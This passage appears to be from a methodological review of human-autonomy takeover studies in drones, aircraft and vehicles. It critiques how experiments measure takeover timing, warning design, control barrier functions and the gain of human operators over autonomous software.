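A researcher who has already seen the data can therefore choose the winner by choosing the weights, and can do so in good faith, since it is easy to find reasons for preferring either speed or accuracy. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the formula before collecting data and basing it on the consequences of each error. Abioye and colleagues note that accuracy matters more when rescue teams are scarce, because a team sent to a decoy arrives later at a real casualty. Plain accuracy gives sending a team to a decoy the same weight as leaving an injured person behind. A rescue service could instead state in advance how many minutes of delay it would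 accept to avoid each error.

Researchers also need to decide in advance how to scale speed. Dividing by the fastest participant's rate instead of the rate needed to finish would change how much a difference of one target counts, even with the same weights. Publishing speed and accuracy separately at least lets readers apply their own weights.

### When only a person can do the job

In the casualty study, the software did not process the pictures. HARIS fetched them from a database and waited for the participant to classify them. A swarm running alone would have scored zero, so any correct answer from a person would have been a gain over autonomy. That gain would mostly reflect the decision to leave image recognition out of the software.

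Even a very crude rule would have been a fairer comparison. Software that labelled every picture a casualty without examining it would be right for 5 of the 8 targets in the smaller mission, or 62.5%. Nine people averaged 64% when Abioye and colleagues tested the pictures before the main study. In the main study, the group with poor pictures exceeded 64% but classified only 4.7 of the 8 targets per person. With the published weights, the crude rule would overtake that group if it labelled about 5.2 targets per mission. It would also send rescuers to every decoy it found, which is another reason to doubt the weights.

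Hunt and colleagues' demonstration is less lopsided, since its drones can identify casualties unaided once they arrive, but only the person can use the blurred picture on the way. If a human-drone team outperformed the swarm alone, the likely reason would be that the person supplied information the software could not use. This would be a useful finding, because it would support letting software fly the drones while a person reads the pictures, at least until the drones carry a good image classifier.

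It would be weak evidence about takeover, which is valuable only if the person can tell when to replace the software and when to leave it alone. Participants in the casualty study never had to make that judgement about the pictures, because the software made no decisions about them that a person could wrongly overrule. Campagner and colleagues subtract the share of right answers that people make wrong. That share was necessarily zero here, so the person's measured contribution could not be negative.

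The demonstration does allow such losses, because a person can dismiss a real casualty that the drone would have recognised a minute later. Reassigning drones is also genuine takeover, but the single score combines its effect with that of reading pictures early. Researchers could separate the two by running one version in which people can only reassign drones and another in which they can only make early calls. They could also give the autonomous swarm an image classifier that makes early calls when it is confident. If people still improved the score, they would be correcting the software rather than supplying an ability it lacked.

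### A job that software could have done

The person's job in the parcel-delivery version of HARIS would be easy to automate. *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime* (Abioye, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 60 people each. The swarm had to deliver 40 parcels within six minutes and a budget of £2,000. The software sent each free drone to the nearest delivery point, and the participant could only add or remove drones, keeping between three and ten in the air. More drones finished sooner but cost more to run, at 0.1 × n² + 1.3 pounds per second for n drones.

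In the first experiment, every participant flew one mission with a forecast of the finishing time and one without, and half started in each condition. The forecast came from a mathematical model of the swarm's movements and batteries, and also showed how adding or removing a drone would change the finishing time. Of the 60 participants, 46 finished in time with the forecast and 29 without it. Participants delivered an average of 39.6 parcels with the forecast (standard deviation 1.3) and 38.8 without it (standard deviation 1.7). The average mission took 314 seconds with the forecast and 329 without it, but the standard deviation was about 36 seconds in each condition, more than twice the difference, so the times overlapped heavily. Workload was practically the same in both conditions.

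However, only four people with the forecast and three without it delivered everything in time and within the £2,000 budget. Abioye and colleagues concluded that the budget had been too strict and also counted missions that cost up to 10% more. On that measure, 35 missions succeeded with the forecast and 19 without it. They are open about the change and it seems reasonable, but they made it after seeing the results, and it increased the difference from one mission to sixteen. A pilot study would have shown beforehand that the budget was too tight.

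None of the three experiments tested the swarm without a human operator, although this would have been easy to add. The researchers could have run the swarm at each fixed size from three to ten drones. They could also have connected the forecast directly to the buttons, so that the software added a drone whenever the predicted finish time exceeded six minutes. One participant described doing almost exactly this by hand. Without those runs, we can't tell from the results whether the operator helped the swarm or just did slowly what a short program would do immediately.

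The same doubt applies to *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), which used HARIS only to record video clips. The researchers showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 drones and asked for the colour of the one that vanished. When the swarm grew by eight drones from one clip to the next, accuracy was lower than for an unchanged swarm of the same size. This finding about human attention is useful because an operator who loses track of the drones will also miss the moment to take over. But the researchers acknowledge that software could often flag a missing drone.

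The second delivery experiment replaced the real forecast with a random one, which always predicted a finish between 200 and 400 seconds away, even with one parcel left. As in the first experiment, 46 of 60 people finished in time, compared with 25 without any forecast. People also used more drones, perhaps because the random numbers worried them. The real forecast still seems to have helped with cost, because only 25 missions with the random one finished within the wider budget, compared with 35 in the first experiment. But its apparent effect on finishing in time could have come largely from having a number on the screen. A takeover study that gives the hybrid arm an extra warning display runs the same risk. Adding a group with a meaningless version of the display would show how much of the gain came from the content of the warnings.

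## When the system asks the person to take over

In the airport simulator, operators had to notice trouble on their own. A take-over request can alert an operator to trouble that the software detects, but the operator may then have just a few seconds to work out what is wrong. Most research on these requests concerns cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. Drone researchers have borrowed many of its methods, including ways of timing a takeover.

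### The timeline of one takeover

Suppose a drone's position sensor fails and the software begins to steer the drone towards a radio mast. If a takeover saves the drone, seven moments matter:

1. Event: the sensor fails, and from here on the software will hit the mast if nobody steps in.
2. Detection: the software registers that something is wrong.
3. Request: a message tells the operator to take control.
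4. Response: the operator does something measurable, such as pressing the button that gives them control.
5. First useful action: the operator gives the first command that makes a collision less likely.
6. Recovery: the drone is a safe distance from the mast and moving away.
7. Return of control: the software resumes flying.

Each interval needs its own measure, and usually a count or margin to go with the time.

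| Interval | Time to measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | Detection delay | Share of events the software never detects |
| Detection to request | Request delay | Number of requests when nothing was wrong |
| Request to response | Response time | Share of requests with no response |
| Response to first useful action | Action delay | Share of first commands that made things worse |
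| First useful action to recovery | Recovery time | Smallest distance from the hazard on the way |
| Recovery to return of control | Holding time | Whether another takeover soon follows |

A simulator logs button presses automatically, but researchers have to decide which command counts as useful. They can rerun the mission from just before the command, with the same seed but without the command. If the drone gets closer to the mast in the rerun, the command was useful. Researchers also have to set a threshold for recovery in advance, such as 50 metres from the mast.

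Many driving studies report a single "takeover time" instead. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on the subject. The international standard ISO 21959:2020 defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the start of manual driving, but researchers interpret "start" in two ways. Some measure until the driver's hands are back on the wheel or the driver presses a button. Others, including Liang and colleagues, measure until the first deliberate input, whether or not it helps. An input usually counts as deliberate if the driver turns the steering wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal beyond 10%.

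Measuring the return of control also requires more than one number. *AURA* (2026), a paper on shared control for navigating cities, measures both the share of time under human control and the number of takeovers per unit of time. In its tests, takeovers became less frequent when each one lasted longer, because some problems that would have triggered another takeover arose while the person was still in control. A low takeover rate can therefore mean either that the software rarely needs help or that people keep control for a long time.

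### Why a fast response can be a bad one

Suppose the request reaches the operator when the drone is 120 metres from the mast and flying at 10 metres per second. The drone needs 30 metres to turn clear, so the operator has nine seconds to start the turn. One operator takes control after 1.5 seconds and climbs, but meets strong wind that pushes the drone onwards, starts to turn only after ten seconds, and loses the drone. Another studies the display for five seconds, then takes control, turns at once and clears the mast, despite the slower response time.

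The nine seconds are the time budget, which is how long the person has to act effectively after a request. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers with short budgets take over quickly but poorly, partly because they overreact. Takeovers improve as the budget grows but get worse again when it is unnecessarily long, perhaps partly because drivers can mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

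Response times are therefore hard to compare between studies with different time budgets. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), a driving-simulator study, the request came 4, 8 or 12 seconds before the car stopped driving itself. A driver who takes six seconds to respond is too late if the budget is four. If researchers average only the takeovers that happened in time, the shortest budget will tend to produce the shortest average because it excludes the slow ones.

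Average takeover times also hide the slowest people, who are most at risk. Liang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but individual case averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses, so a time budget set at the average would be too short for many people. The share of operators who act usefully within the budget is a better measure of safety.

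Recording only the moment when control switches can make a person's response seem later than it was. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads from cars with driver assistance. They examined 6,206 in detail, excluding those in which the driver was only turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the assistance switched off in 65.6% of cases.

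In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) for these cases. In 78.5% of them, its minimum was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. The drivers didn't necessarily make things worse, because the cars were already closing and braking takes time to work. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch. By one common definition, many drivers had already completed the takeover while the danger was still growing.

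### Spoken requests and the right choice

Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024), in *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied what information a takeover request should give a drone operator. They recruited 400 participants online and didn't require experience with drones. Each participant watched ten videos from a simulated drone's camera, with icons around the edge showing information including altitude, wind, battery and distance to the nearest obstacle. The drone flew itself for 20 to 30 seconds before a problem occurred.

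A beep began a ten-second request period, after which the video ended and the participant had seven seconds to choose one of six options: go up, down, left or right, land immediately, or land at a named place. At least one option was right and at least one was wrong. In one scenario, the drone was in strong wind at high altitude with a mountain in view. A participant who looked only at the camera picture might climb to avoid the mountain, but the drone needed to descend out of the wind.

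Gundappa and colleagues divided the participants into five equal groups:

- beeps only
- a beep, with the relevant icons highlighted in yellow
- a beep, highlighted icons and a spoken sentence, such as "The drone is flying in strong wind at a very high altitude"
- a beep, highlighted icons and spoken fragments, such as "Strong wind! High altitude!"
- a beep and a spoken sentence, with each icon highlighted only once the voice had mentioned it

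Over all 20 scenarios, participants chose correctly 48.7% of the time with beeps only, 51.3% with highlighted icons and 57.3% with icons and a sentence. Gundappa and colleagues then dropped seven scenarios and ran their significance tests on the other 13, where the figures were 48.7%, 56.9% and 67.6%. In those 13, the group given icons and a sentence did significantly better than both other groups.

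Gundappa and colleagues had an understandable reason for dropping the seven scenarios, but they found it by looking at the answers. In two, the landing options were unclear. In the other five, the drone had a damaged propeller or camera and an obstacle ahead, and many people chose to land immediately although an icon showed that landing was impossible. The researchers argue that these participants had noticed the problem, as the takeover request was meant to make them do, but had then reacted wrongly.

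An operator's employer would also care about the reaction. If every scenario counts equally, the published percentages imply that in the seven dropped scenarios the sentence group was right about 38% of the time, compared with 41% for icons and 49% for beeps only. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the more informative request reduced accuracy in those scenarios. People who heard about the damaged propeller may have been keener to land and paid less attention to the icon that ruled out landing, which the request did not highlight.

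Fragments had no advantage over full sentences. Participants who heard sentences chose correctly slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068), and response times were about the same. But the design gave fragments little chance to save time, because participants couldn't answer until the ten-second request period was over. In the example, the fragments took 2.1 seconds to speak and the sentence took 3.2. To find out whether fragments are faster, researchers would have to let people act as soon as they were ready and time them from the beep.

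Highlighting the icons in step with the voice didn't help either. Gundappa and colleagues say in their abstract that it slowed people down, but the difference they report in the results is just short of significant (p = 0.063).

Average response times were around three seconds in all conditions, and Gundappa and colleagues suggest that five seconds might be enough instead of seven. But those three seconds came after ten seconds in which participants could already think about the problem. Participants also had nothing else to do, whereas a real operator might be looking at another drone when the beep sounds. Gundappa and colleagues recommend repeating the study in a laboratory with a second task.

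Participants chose a response from a menu and never flew the drone, so the study covers nothing later on the timeline. It also has no comparison arm in which the drone acted autonomously. Participants had learned a few rules, for example that wind is stronger higher up and that a drone with a damaged propeller needs more room to land, and Gundappa and colleagues expected them to combine these with the icons and the picture. A short program with the same rules and sensor readings could probably have solved many of the scenarios, perhaps more than the 57% that participants solved with the best-performing request.

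### A ground vehicle with a drone as scout

In the spoken-request experiment, every video ended with a person choosing what to do. *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, compared take-over requests with full autonomy. The operator could take over a ground vehicle. A drone scouted about ten seconds ahead of it, and the drone's camera picture appeared in a corner of the operator's screen.

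The 33 participants watched two simulated missions of about ten minutes each. Each mission consisted of ten videos in which the ground vehicle stopped in front of a possible obstacle. In the autonomous mission, the vehicle waited briefly and drove on, and the participant couldn't intervene. In the assisted mission, the vehicle issued a request, and the participant chose to let it continue or to take over. About half the participants did the autonomous mission first.

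The thesis can't show which arrangement performed better, as Andersson and Othman acknowledge. Participants made no decisions in the autonomous mission. In the assisted mission, each video ended as soon as they made a choice, so nobody drove the vehicle and no takeover succeeded or failed. The two missions can still be used to compare the operator's state.

| Average rating | Autonomous mission | Mission with requests |
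|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (20-point scale) | 6.46 | 6.27 |
| Responsibility for the outcome (1 to 7) | 2.94 | 3.85 |
| Reliability of the system (1 to 7) | 5.15 | 4.66 |
| Confidence in the decisions (1 to 7) | 6.11 | 6.19 |

Participants felt significantly more responsible when they received requests, and they considered the system significantly less reliable. Mental demand and confidence did not differ. Andersson and Othman caution against drawing strong conclusions from the workload result, because the missions were short and taking over involved no driving. They also used only one of the six NASA-TLX scales.

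Andersson and Othman suggest that the lower reliability rating may be partly due to how the videos ended. Participants saw the vehicle drive on safely in the autonomous mission, but never found out what happened in the assisted mission. The two researchers also suggest that people may regard a system that asks for help as less reliable.

Andersson and Othman's thesis is more informative about when people take over. In half of the requests they analysed, the drone's picture showed a truck or fallen logs blocking the road, although the ground vehicle's camera showed that the way was clear. Participants took over in 31.8% of these cases (42 of 132), compared with 7.6% (10 of 132) when both pictures showed a clear road. Each person made four choices of each kind.

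The road was clear every time and the autonomous vehicle got through the same scenes unaided, so none of the 52 takeovers was necessary and there were no failures for a person to correct. Andersson and Othman included some videos with real obstacles, but only for variety, and left them out of the analysis. Those videos could have shown how often people let the vehicle continue when they should have stepped in, and without them a participant who ignored every request would have a perfect record.

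A production mistake affected the decision times. The drone's earlier photograph of the spot was supposed to appear with the request, but it appeared four seconds early in one kind of truck scene and seven seconds early in the log scenes. The truck scene with no conflict had no early photograph. Participants took an average of 3.57 seconds to choose after the request, but in most scenes they had already had a warning.

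Andersson and Othman expected conflicting pictures to slow people down but found no significant difference. However, every scene with conflicting pictures included an early warning, compared with half of the scenes without a conflict, so the extra time to think could have hidden a real delay.

### STARSKY and control that moves the other way

STARSKY is a 3D flight simulator in which people fly whole missions, so its results could in principle cover the entire timeline. Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues built it to test STAR, a program that divides tasks between a pilot and software. They come from the defence company Thales, the research centre of the French air force academy and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Their paper, *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (2026), describes STAR as a proof of concept and the experiment as a pilot study.

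Unlike with a take-over request, the person in STAR starts out flying, and the program recommends that the software take control for a while. When the pilot accepts, control moves from the person to the software, which is the reverse of a takeover as defined here.

STAR first turns raw sensor data into features a program can use. It then compares what the pilot and the software can each do, and sorts tasks, such as holding altitude or adjusting the route, into those the software could perform and those that must stay with the pilot. Finally, a machine-learning model predicts who would do a given task best. Paul and colleagues don't give the rule that triggers a recommendation, and they tested STAR with what they call a simplified autonomous agent.

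The paper describes three ways of working with STAR. In manual control, the pilot makes all the decisions. In dynamic control, STAR recommends handing over and the pilot accepts or refuses. In automatic control, the software takes over by itself when certain criteria are met. The experiment did not include automatic control. Its three conditions were a reference condition with no assistance, a manual condition in which the pilot could switch on a simple autopilot for altitude and heading, and the dynamic condition.

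Participants played the pilot of a Rafale fighter in a fictional war. They had to strike several ground targets, refuel in the air after the second strike, avoid forbidden airspace and surface-to-air missiles, and land at a set base. They also handled radio messages and used information from an accompanying drone. After two ten-minute training sessions, they flew the mission six times, twice in each condition, with only details such as map coordinates and radio frequencies changed.

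| Average per flight | No assistance | Pilot-activated autopilot | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 64.4% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| Missed strikes | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Mission time (minutes) | 10.4 | 10.5 | 9.3 |
| NASA-TLX workload (out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that more autonomy improved performance and reduced workload, but they don't report the number of participants or any significance tests. The averages fit eight flights per condition, which would mean four people flying each condition twice. The paper's map shows three targets, so eight flights would make 24 strikes, and the percentages would correspond to 8, 3 and 2 misses. If so, the AI recommendations beat the ordinary autopilot by one strike.

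The order of the flights is another problem. Everyone flew without assistance, then with the autopilot, then with recommendations, and then repeated the three in the same order. Each flight with recommendations therefore came right after one with the autopilot, and if practice added 7.5 points per flight, it would account for the whole lead of recommendations over the autopilot. That much improvement is plausible for people with only 20 minutes of training on such a complicated mission.

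Reversing the order in the second round would have given every condition the same average position and cancelled a steady practice effect. Paul and colleagues could still check for a practice effect by comparing the third flight, which was the first with recommendations, with the fourth, which had no assistance. A drop in performance on the fourth flight, despite the extra practice, would support their conclusion.

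Even with more people and a better order, this design couldn't measure a gain over autonomy, because the software never flew the mission alone. Paul and colleagues also don't report how often pilots accepted the recommendations. They suggest that future studies record the percentage of takeovers.

### Separating the alert from the transfer

A takeover request warns the person that something is wrong and either gives them control or asks them to take it. If missions go better with requests, the warning or the change of control could be the reason. An operator who already has a takeover button might have needed only the warning.

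A system can warn a person without making clear whether they should take over. In *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones*, a position paper that draws on interviews with Thai firefighters, Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues point out that an automated system may detect a sudden rise in temperature without clearly signalling that someone should take control.

None of the three experiments fully separates the effect of the alert from that of the transfer. Gundappa and colleagues varied the information but asked everyone to take over, so they measured the effect of a better alert but not of the transfer. In the Chalmers thesis, the assisted mission introduced the request and the decision together, so either could have made participants feel more responsible. In STARSKY, a pilot could refuse a recommendation and still benefit from it, for example by noticing that the aircraft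 was too low and correcting the altitude by hand. The dynamic condition also included software that could fly to the next goal, which the ordinary autopilot apparently could not.

The remedy is an extra condition in which the operator gets an alert without a transfer. The alert should come at the same moment as the request, with the same sound and the same explanation of the problem. The software keeps flying, and the operator can take over if they choose. Together with an autonomous arm and an arm in which people can take over but get no alerts, this makes four conditions. Suppose they win the following numbers of missions out of 100:

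| Condition | Wins | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, no takeover possible | 70 | |
| Takeover possible, no alert | 72 | +2 |
| Takeover possible, with alert | 81 | +9 |
| Request that transfers control | 78 | −3 |

The four rows together show that the alert added nine wins and that forcing the transfer lost three. A study with only the first and last rows would report only that take-over requests gained eight missions. A sensible designer would keep the alert and leave the software in control until the operator decided to take over. The nine extra wins would still depend on the operator having controls to steer the drone.

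Researchers could also lock the controls after the alert. Mission scores would then differ from those in the autonomous arm only by chance, but the researchers could ask the operator what was wrong and what they would do. In the spoken-request experiment, asking this would have shown who missed the damaged propeller and who noticed it but chose a place where they couldn't land.

The autonomous arm needs the same warning as the operator. Software that can request a takeover has already detected a problem, and it could respond by making the drone hover, climb or land. If the autonomous drone flies on towards the mast despite the detection, the hybrid arm gets credit for a warning that the software could have acted on alone.

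## Flying a surveillance mission with an automated pilot

Software that detects a hazard can steer around it instead of asking a person for help. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) studied how this affects the person on board. They put people with little or no flying experience in a mock aircraft cabin with an automated pilot and had them look for armed ships off San Diego. *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024) gives the full design. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, by the same team in the same year, compares two versions of the automated pilot.

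### One operator with two automated pilots

The operator plays an intelligence analyst who classifies ships on a map while the software flies. Each enemy ship has a weapons zone around it, and the aircraft takes damage inside the zone. The aircraft has to get close enough for its sensors to work without flying into a zone.

The "Waypoint" pilot follows a preset search pattern and ignores the enemy ships. The operator can take over at any time by clicking on the map to send the aircraft somewhere else. This is the only way to avoid an enemy ship on the search path.

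The "Collision Avoidance" pilot also flies a search pattern, but steers around the weapons zones by itself. The operator can still set waypoints, and the pilot flies to them while keeping clear of the zones. The operator therefore has less authority than with the Waypoint pilot.

Both of these are hybrid arms, because the operator could take over in every mission. The experiment therefore has no autonomous arm for either pilot.

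### How a control barrier function works

The Collision Avoidance pilot relies on control barrier functions. Such a function turns the aircraft's position into a safety margin, h, which is positive where the aircraft is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The software allows only commands that satisfy this inequality:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

The positive constant γ (gamma) sets how fast the aircraft may use up its margin. The margin may shrink quickly when h is large but not at all when h is zero, so an aircraft that starts on the safe side stays there as long as it always has a command that satisfies the inequality. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) is a standard reference on the theory.

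Suppose an aircraft flies straight towards a ship and must stay at least 2,000 metres away. Then h is the distance minus 2,000, and it shrinks at the closing speed, so the inequality becomes:

closing speed ≤ γ × (distance − 2,000)

With γ at 0.1 per second, the aircraft may close at up to 100 metres per second when it is 3,000 metres away, 50 at 2,500 metres and 10 at 2,100 metres. At 2,000 metres, it has to stop closing, though it can turn and fly around the ship. With γ at 1, it could keep closing at 100 metres per second until it was 2,100 metres away.

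Flying from 3,000 to 2,100 metres takes 9 seconds at that constant speed, but about 23 seconds at the highest speeds that the smaller γ allows. Both settings maintain the minimum distance in this idealised example, where the aircraft can change speed instantly. Part of the delay a barrier causes can therefore come from its tuning.

The simulator has one such inequality for each enemy ship. At each moment, the software starts from the command that would take the aircraft to its next waypoint and looks for the closest command that satisfies every inequality. If the original command already satisfies them all, the software leaves it unchanged.

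Sometimes no allowed command exists. For example, if an aircraft between two ships must stay at least 2,000 metres from each, it has no safe position between them once they are less than 4,000 metres apart. In some of the busier missions, the software failed to find an allowed command, and the aircraft flew on into a weapons zone without any warning to the operator. A take-over request would have been easy to add, because the software can detect when its calculation has failed.

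Barrier functions also work on real aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from September 2024 on a modified F-16 in which software corrected a human pilot, the reverse of takeover. In one test, h was the aircraft's altitude minus a floor of 18,700 feet, and the pilot deliberately tried to descend through that floor. The software kept the aircraft above it by mixing the pilot's commands with a preset safe manoeuvre, giving the manoeuvre more weight as h shrank.

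### Eight missions per person

Agbeyibor and colleagues analysed data from 27 people, 22 of whom had no flight experience. They tested the two automated pilots already described and two others: a "Collaborative" pilot that could refuse the operator's waypoints, and a "Search Optimization" pilot that suggested new search patterns for the operator to accept or reject.

Everyone flew eight missions, one with each pilot at each of two workload levels. The low level had 10 ships moving at 5 knots and a simple square search pattern. The high level had 20 ships moving at 15 knots and a ladder-shaped pattern. The number of ships, their speed and the pattern all changed together, so the results can't show which made the missions harder.

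The order of the missions followed a balanced Latin square, in which every condition comes equally often in each position and follows each of the others equally often. With eight conditions, perfect balance requires a multiple of eight people, and this study had 27. Even so, practice distorts these results much less than it could in the airport and STARSKY studies, where everyone had the same order.

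People reported a higher workload on the harder missions. On NASA-TLX scales from 0 to 100, mental demand rose by 9.9 points, effort by 11.5 and frustration by 13.1, while people's rating of their own performance fell by 16.4. Aircraft damage and mission time also rose significantly.

| | Waypoint pilot | Collision Avoidance pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Damage, low workload | negligible | negligible |
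| Damage, high workload | higher | low, apart from some failures |
| Mission time | shorter | longer |
| Spread of the middle half of scores, low workload | 0.083 | 0.069 |
| Spread of the middle half of scores, high workload | 0.163 | 0.057 |
| Passed the awareness question, high workload | 70.3% | 44.4% |

Agbeyibor and colleagues plot damage for each pilot but give no averages or effect sizes for the difference. In a later paper, the team reported up to 20% extra mission time.

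### A score that depends on the worst participant

To weigh damage (D) against time (T), Agbeyibor and colleagues combined them in one score:

score = 1 − ½ × (D / highest D + T / highest T)

The highest values are the worst results of any participant. The researchers conclude from this score that the benefit of avoiding damage outweighed the longer missions. Damage and time have equal weight, but one participant's bad mission can change how much a point of damage counts.

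Suppose one mission takes 300 seconds with 20 points of damage, and another takes 360 seconds with none. The longest mission in the study took 400 seconds. If the worst damage in the study was 100 points, the fast mission scores 0.525 and the undamaged one 0.55. If one participant took 200 points, the fast mission scores 0.575 and ranks above the undamaged one, although neither mission has changed. Scoring damage against a fixed maximum, such as the amount that would destroy the aircraft, would avoid this.

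Agbeyibor and colleagues describe ten outlying damage scores for the Collision Avoidance pilot at high workload, a condition that 27 people flew once each. They left five of these scores off their plot and attribute the other five to failures of the barrier software.

They also argue that the narrow spread of scores with this pilot assures a minimum quality even from the least skilled operator. But the spread they report is the interquartile range, which covers only the middle half of the scores. It excludes the worst quarter, which is needed to measure a minimum and probably includes the worst barrier failures.

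### What the operators noticed and did

After each mission, participants answered one question about what had happened. At high workload, 19 of the 27 answered correctly with the Waypoint pilot and 12 with the Collision Avoidance pilot, a significant difference (p = 0.014). Agbeyibor and colleagues suggest that people may have relied too much on the avoidance software. Eye tracking showed no significant difference between pilots in how long people looked at the display, so looking away does not explain any drop in awareness.

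However, operators were asked different questions with each pilot. In the example for the Waypoint pilot, they had to say how many red targets appeared, and an answer within one of the true number passed. In the example for the Collision Avoidance pilot, they had to say which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. An operator could watch the enemy ships closely and still not know that. Rotating the questions between the pilots would have separated the effect of the pilot from the difficulty of the question.

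Workload varied more with mission difficulty than with the pilot used. The choice of pilot had no significant effect on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure or effort. It did affect frustration (p = 0.0005), which was highest with the Collaborative pilot. Participants said they disliked having their waypoints refused without explanation.

The number of waypoints participants set is the closest measure of takeovers in the data. On average, they set the most with the Collaborative pilot and the fewest with the Waypoint and Search Optimization pilots, though the difference between the pilots was just short of significant (p = 0.051). The Waypoint pilot needed the operator's help most, so the number of takeovers was a poor guide to how much help the software needed. Longer missions also leave more time for clicking, and people may click again when the aircraft does not do what they asked,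 so takeovers per minute would be a better measure.

Participants answered the trust questionnaire only once, after the last mission, so it can't be used to compare their trust in the different pilots. In interviews, most said they would let the software handle general navigation in real life but would be reluctant to trust it close to enemy ships. Those who had experienced a barrier failure said their trust fell afterwards. These answers describe attitudes, but the aircraft was damaged because of how operators relied on the software, as some left the barrier software in control when it failed.

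### Trading safety against time

*Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions* (Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's follow-up experiment and gives exact mission times. In it, 21 people flew with the Waypoint pilot, the Collision Avoidance pilot and a new adaptive version. The 15 or 20 ships no longer moved.

| Pilot | Average mission time | Change from Waypoint | Damage |
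|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | 229 seconds | | likely, especially at high workload |
| Collision Avoidance | 367 seconds | +60% | almost none |
| Adaptive Collision Avoidance | 241 seconds | +5% | almost none |

The adaptive pilot uses eye-tracking glasses. While the operator looks at the main display, the software gradually raises γ, which lets the aircraft approach the weapons zones faster. When the operator looks away, the software lowers γ again. Operators reported the highest workload with the Waypoint pilot and the lowest with the standard Collision Avoidance pilot.

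Jimenez Cortes and colleagues attribute the time saved to the adjustment to attention, but a looser barrier alone might have been enough. γ stayed at 0.1 in the standard pilot and could vary between 0.1 and 10 in the adaptive one, so the adaptive barrier was always at least as loose as the standard one. A fixed γ of 2 or 5 might have produced equally short missions without the glasses. The experiment didn't test this, so it can't separate the effect of tracking attention from the effect of choosing a less cautious setting.

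How much delay is acceptable depends on whether the aircraft carries a crew. Agbeyibor and colleagues note that safety comes first on a crewed aircraft, while an operator might accept more risk to an uncrewed one to finish the mission faster. The same results could therefore justify choosing the Collision Avoidance pilot for a crewed aircraft and the Waypoint pilot for a cheap drone.

### The same operator with weaker and stronger software

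The Waypoint pilot would fly straight through a weapons zone on its path, so the operator, who could see the zone on the map, had an obvious way to help. The Collision Avoidance pilot took over most of the work of avoiding these zones. If researchers had measured how much the operator reduced damage compared with the software flying alone, they would probably have found a large reduction with the Waypoint pilot and a small one with the Collision Avoidance pilot, even though the same people flew with both.

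The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of missions that the software wins alone, r the share of its failures that the operator recovers, and l the share of its successes that the operator loses. Then:

gain over autonomy = r × (1 − p) − l × p

Suppose an operator recovers half of the software's failures and loses 4% of its successes. Over 1,000 missions, three versions of the software would give these results:

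| Software | Wins alone | Recovered failures | Lost successes | Wins with operator | Gain over autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 600 | 200 | 24 | 776 | +176 |
| Strong | 900 | 50 | 36 | 914 | +14 |
| Next version | 950 | 25 | 38 | 937 | −13 |

The operator is equally skilled in every row, but the gain from takeover falls as the software improves. With these rates, the gain reaches zero when the software alone wins about 926 missions in 1,000. Researchers who tested only the weak software would therefore find takeover very valuable, while those who tested only the next version would find it harmful, and each result would be correct for the software tested. The weak software with an operator also wins fewer missions than the strong software alone, so better software is the better choice for someone who can afford only one improvement.

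In practice, r and l would probably change as well. The Waypoint pilot's failures were easy to foresee because its path was on the map. The Collision Avoidance pilot failed rarely and without warning, among crowded ships where a person might not find a safe route either. If the operator recovered only a fifth of the strong software's failures, the gain would drop from +14 to −16.

The change could also be in the opposite direction. The Collision Avoidance pilot prevents some human mistakes by keeping the aircraft out of weapons zones even when the operator's waypoint would take it through one. If l fell to 1% while r stayed at half, the strong software's gain would be +41. Nobody can tell from the weak software's results alone which of these changes will dominate.

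Theory and experiments outside aviation also suggest that adding a person helps less as the software improves. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) analyses teams that follow whichever member is more confident. If the person and the AI are each right 80% of the time, the team can beat both only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.8. As both approach perfect accuracy, their errors have to be almost uncorrelated. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), the language model GPT-4o did better alone than with a person. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, the team came close to beating both the person and the model.

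Researchers who study takeover should therefore test at least two levels of software quality. Drone research has a precedent in *Vigilance and Automation*, where Wohleber and colleagues (2019) varied the reliability of the automation in a simulated surveillance task with 131 participants.

Measuring the gain over autonomy in flying would take four conditions in the Georgia Tech simulator. Participants would fly with both the Waypoint and Collision Avoidance pilots, once able to set waypoints and once not. They would classify the ships in all four conditions. The gain for each pilot would be the difference between its two conditions.

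The two levels should matter to the people who will use the results, such as the software now in service and its likely replacement. A deliberately bad automated pilot would make almost any operator look valuable. Researchers should also publish the software's success rate without human takeover and the rates of recovered failures and lost successes, so that readers can see why the gain changed.

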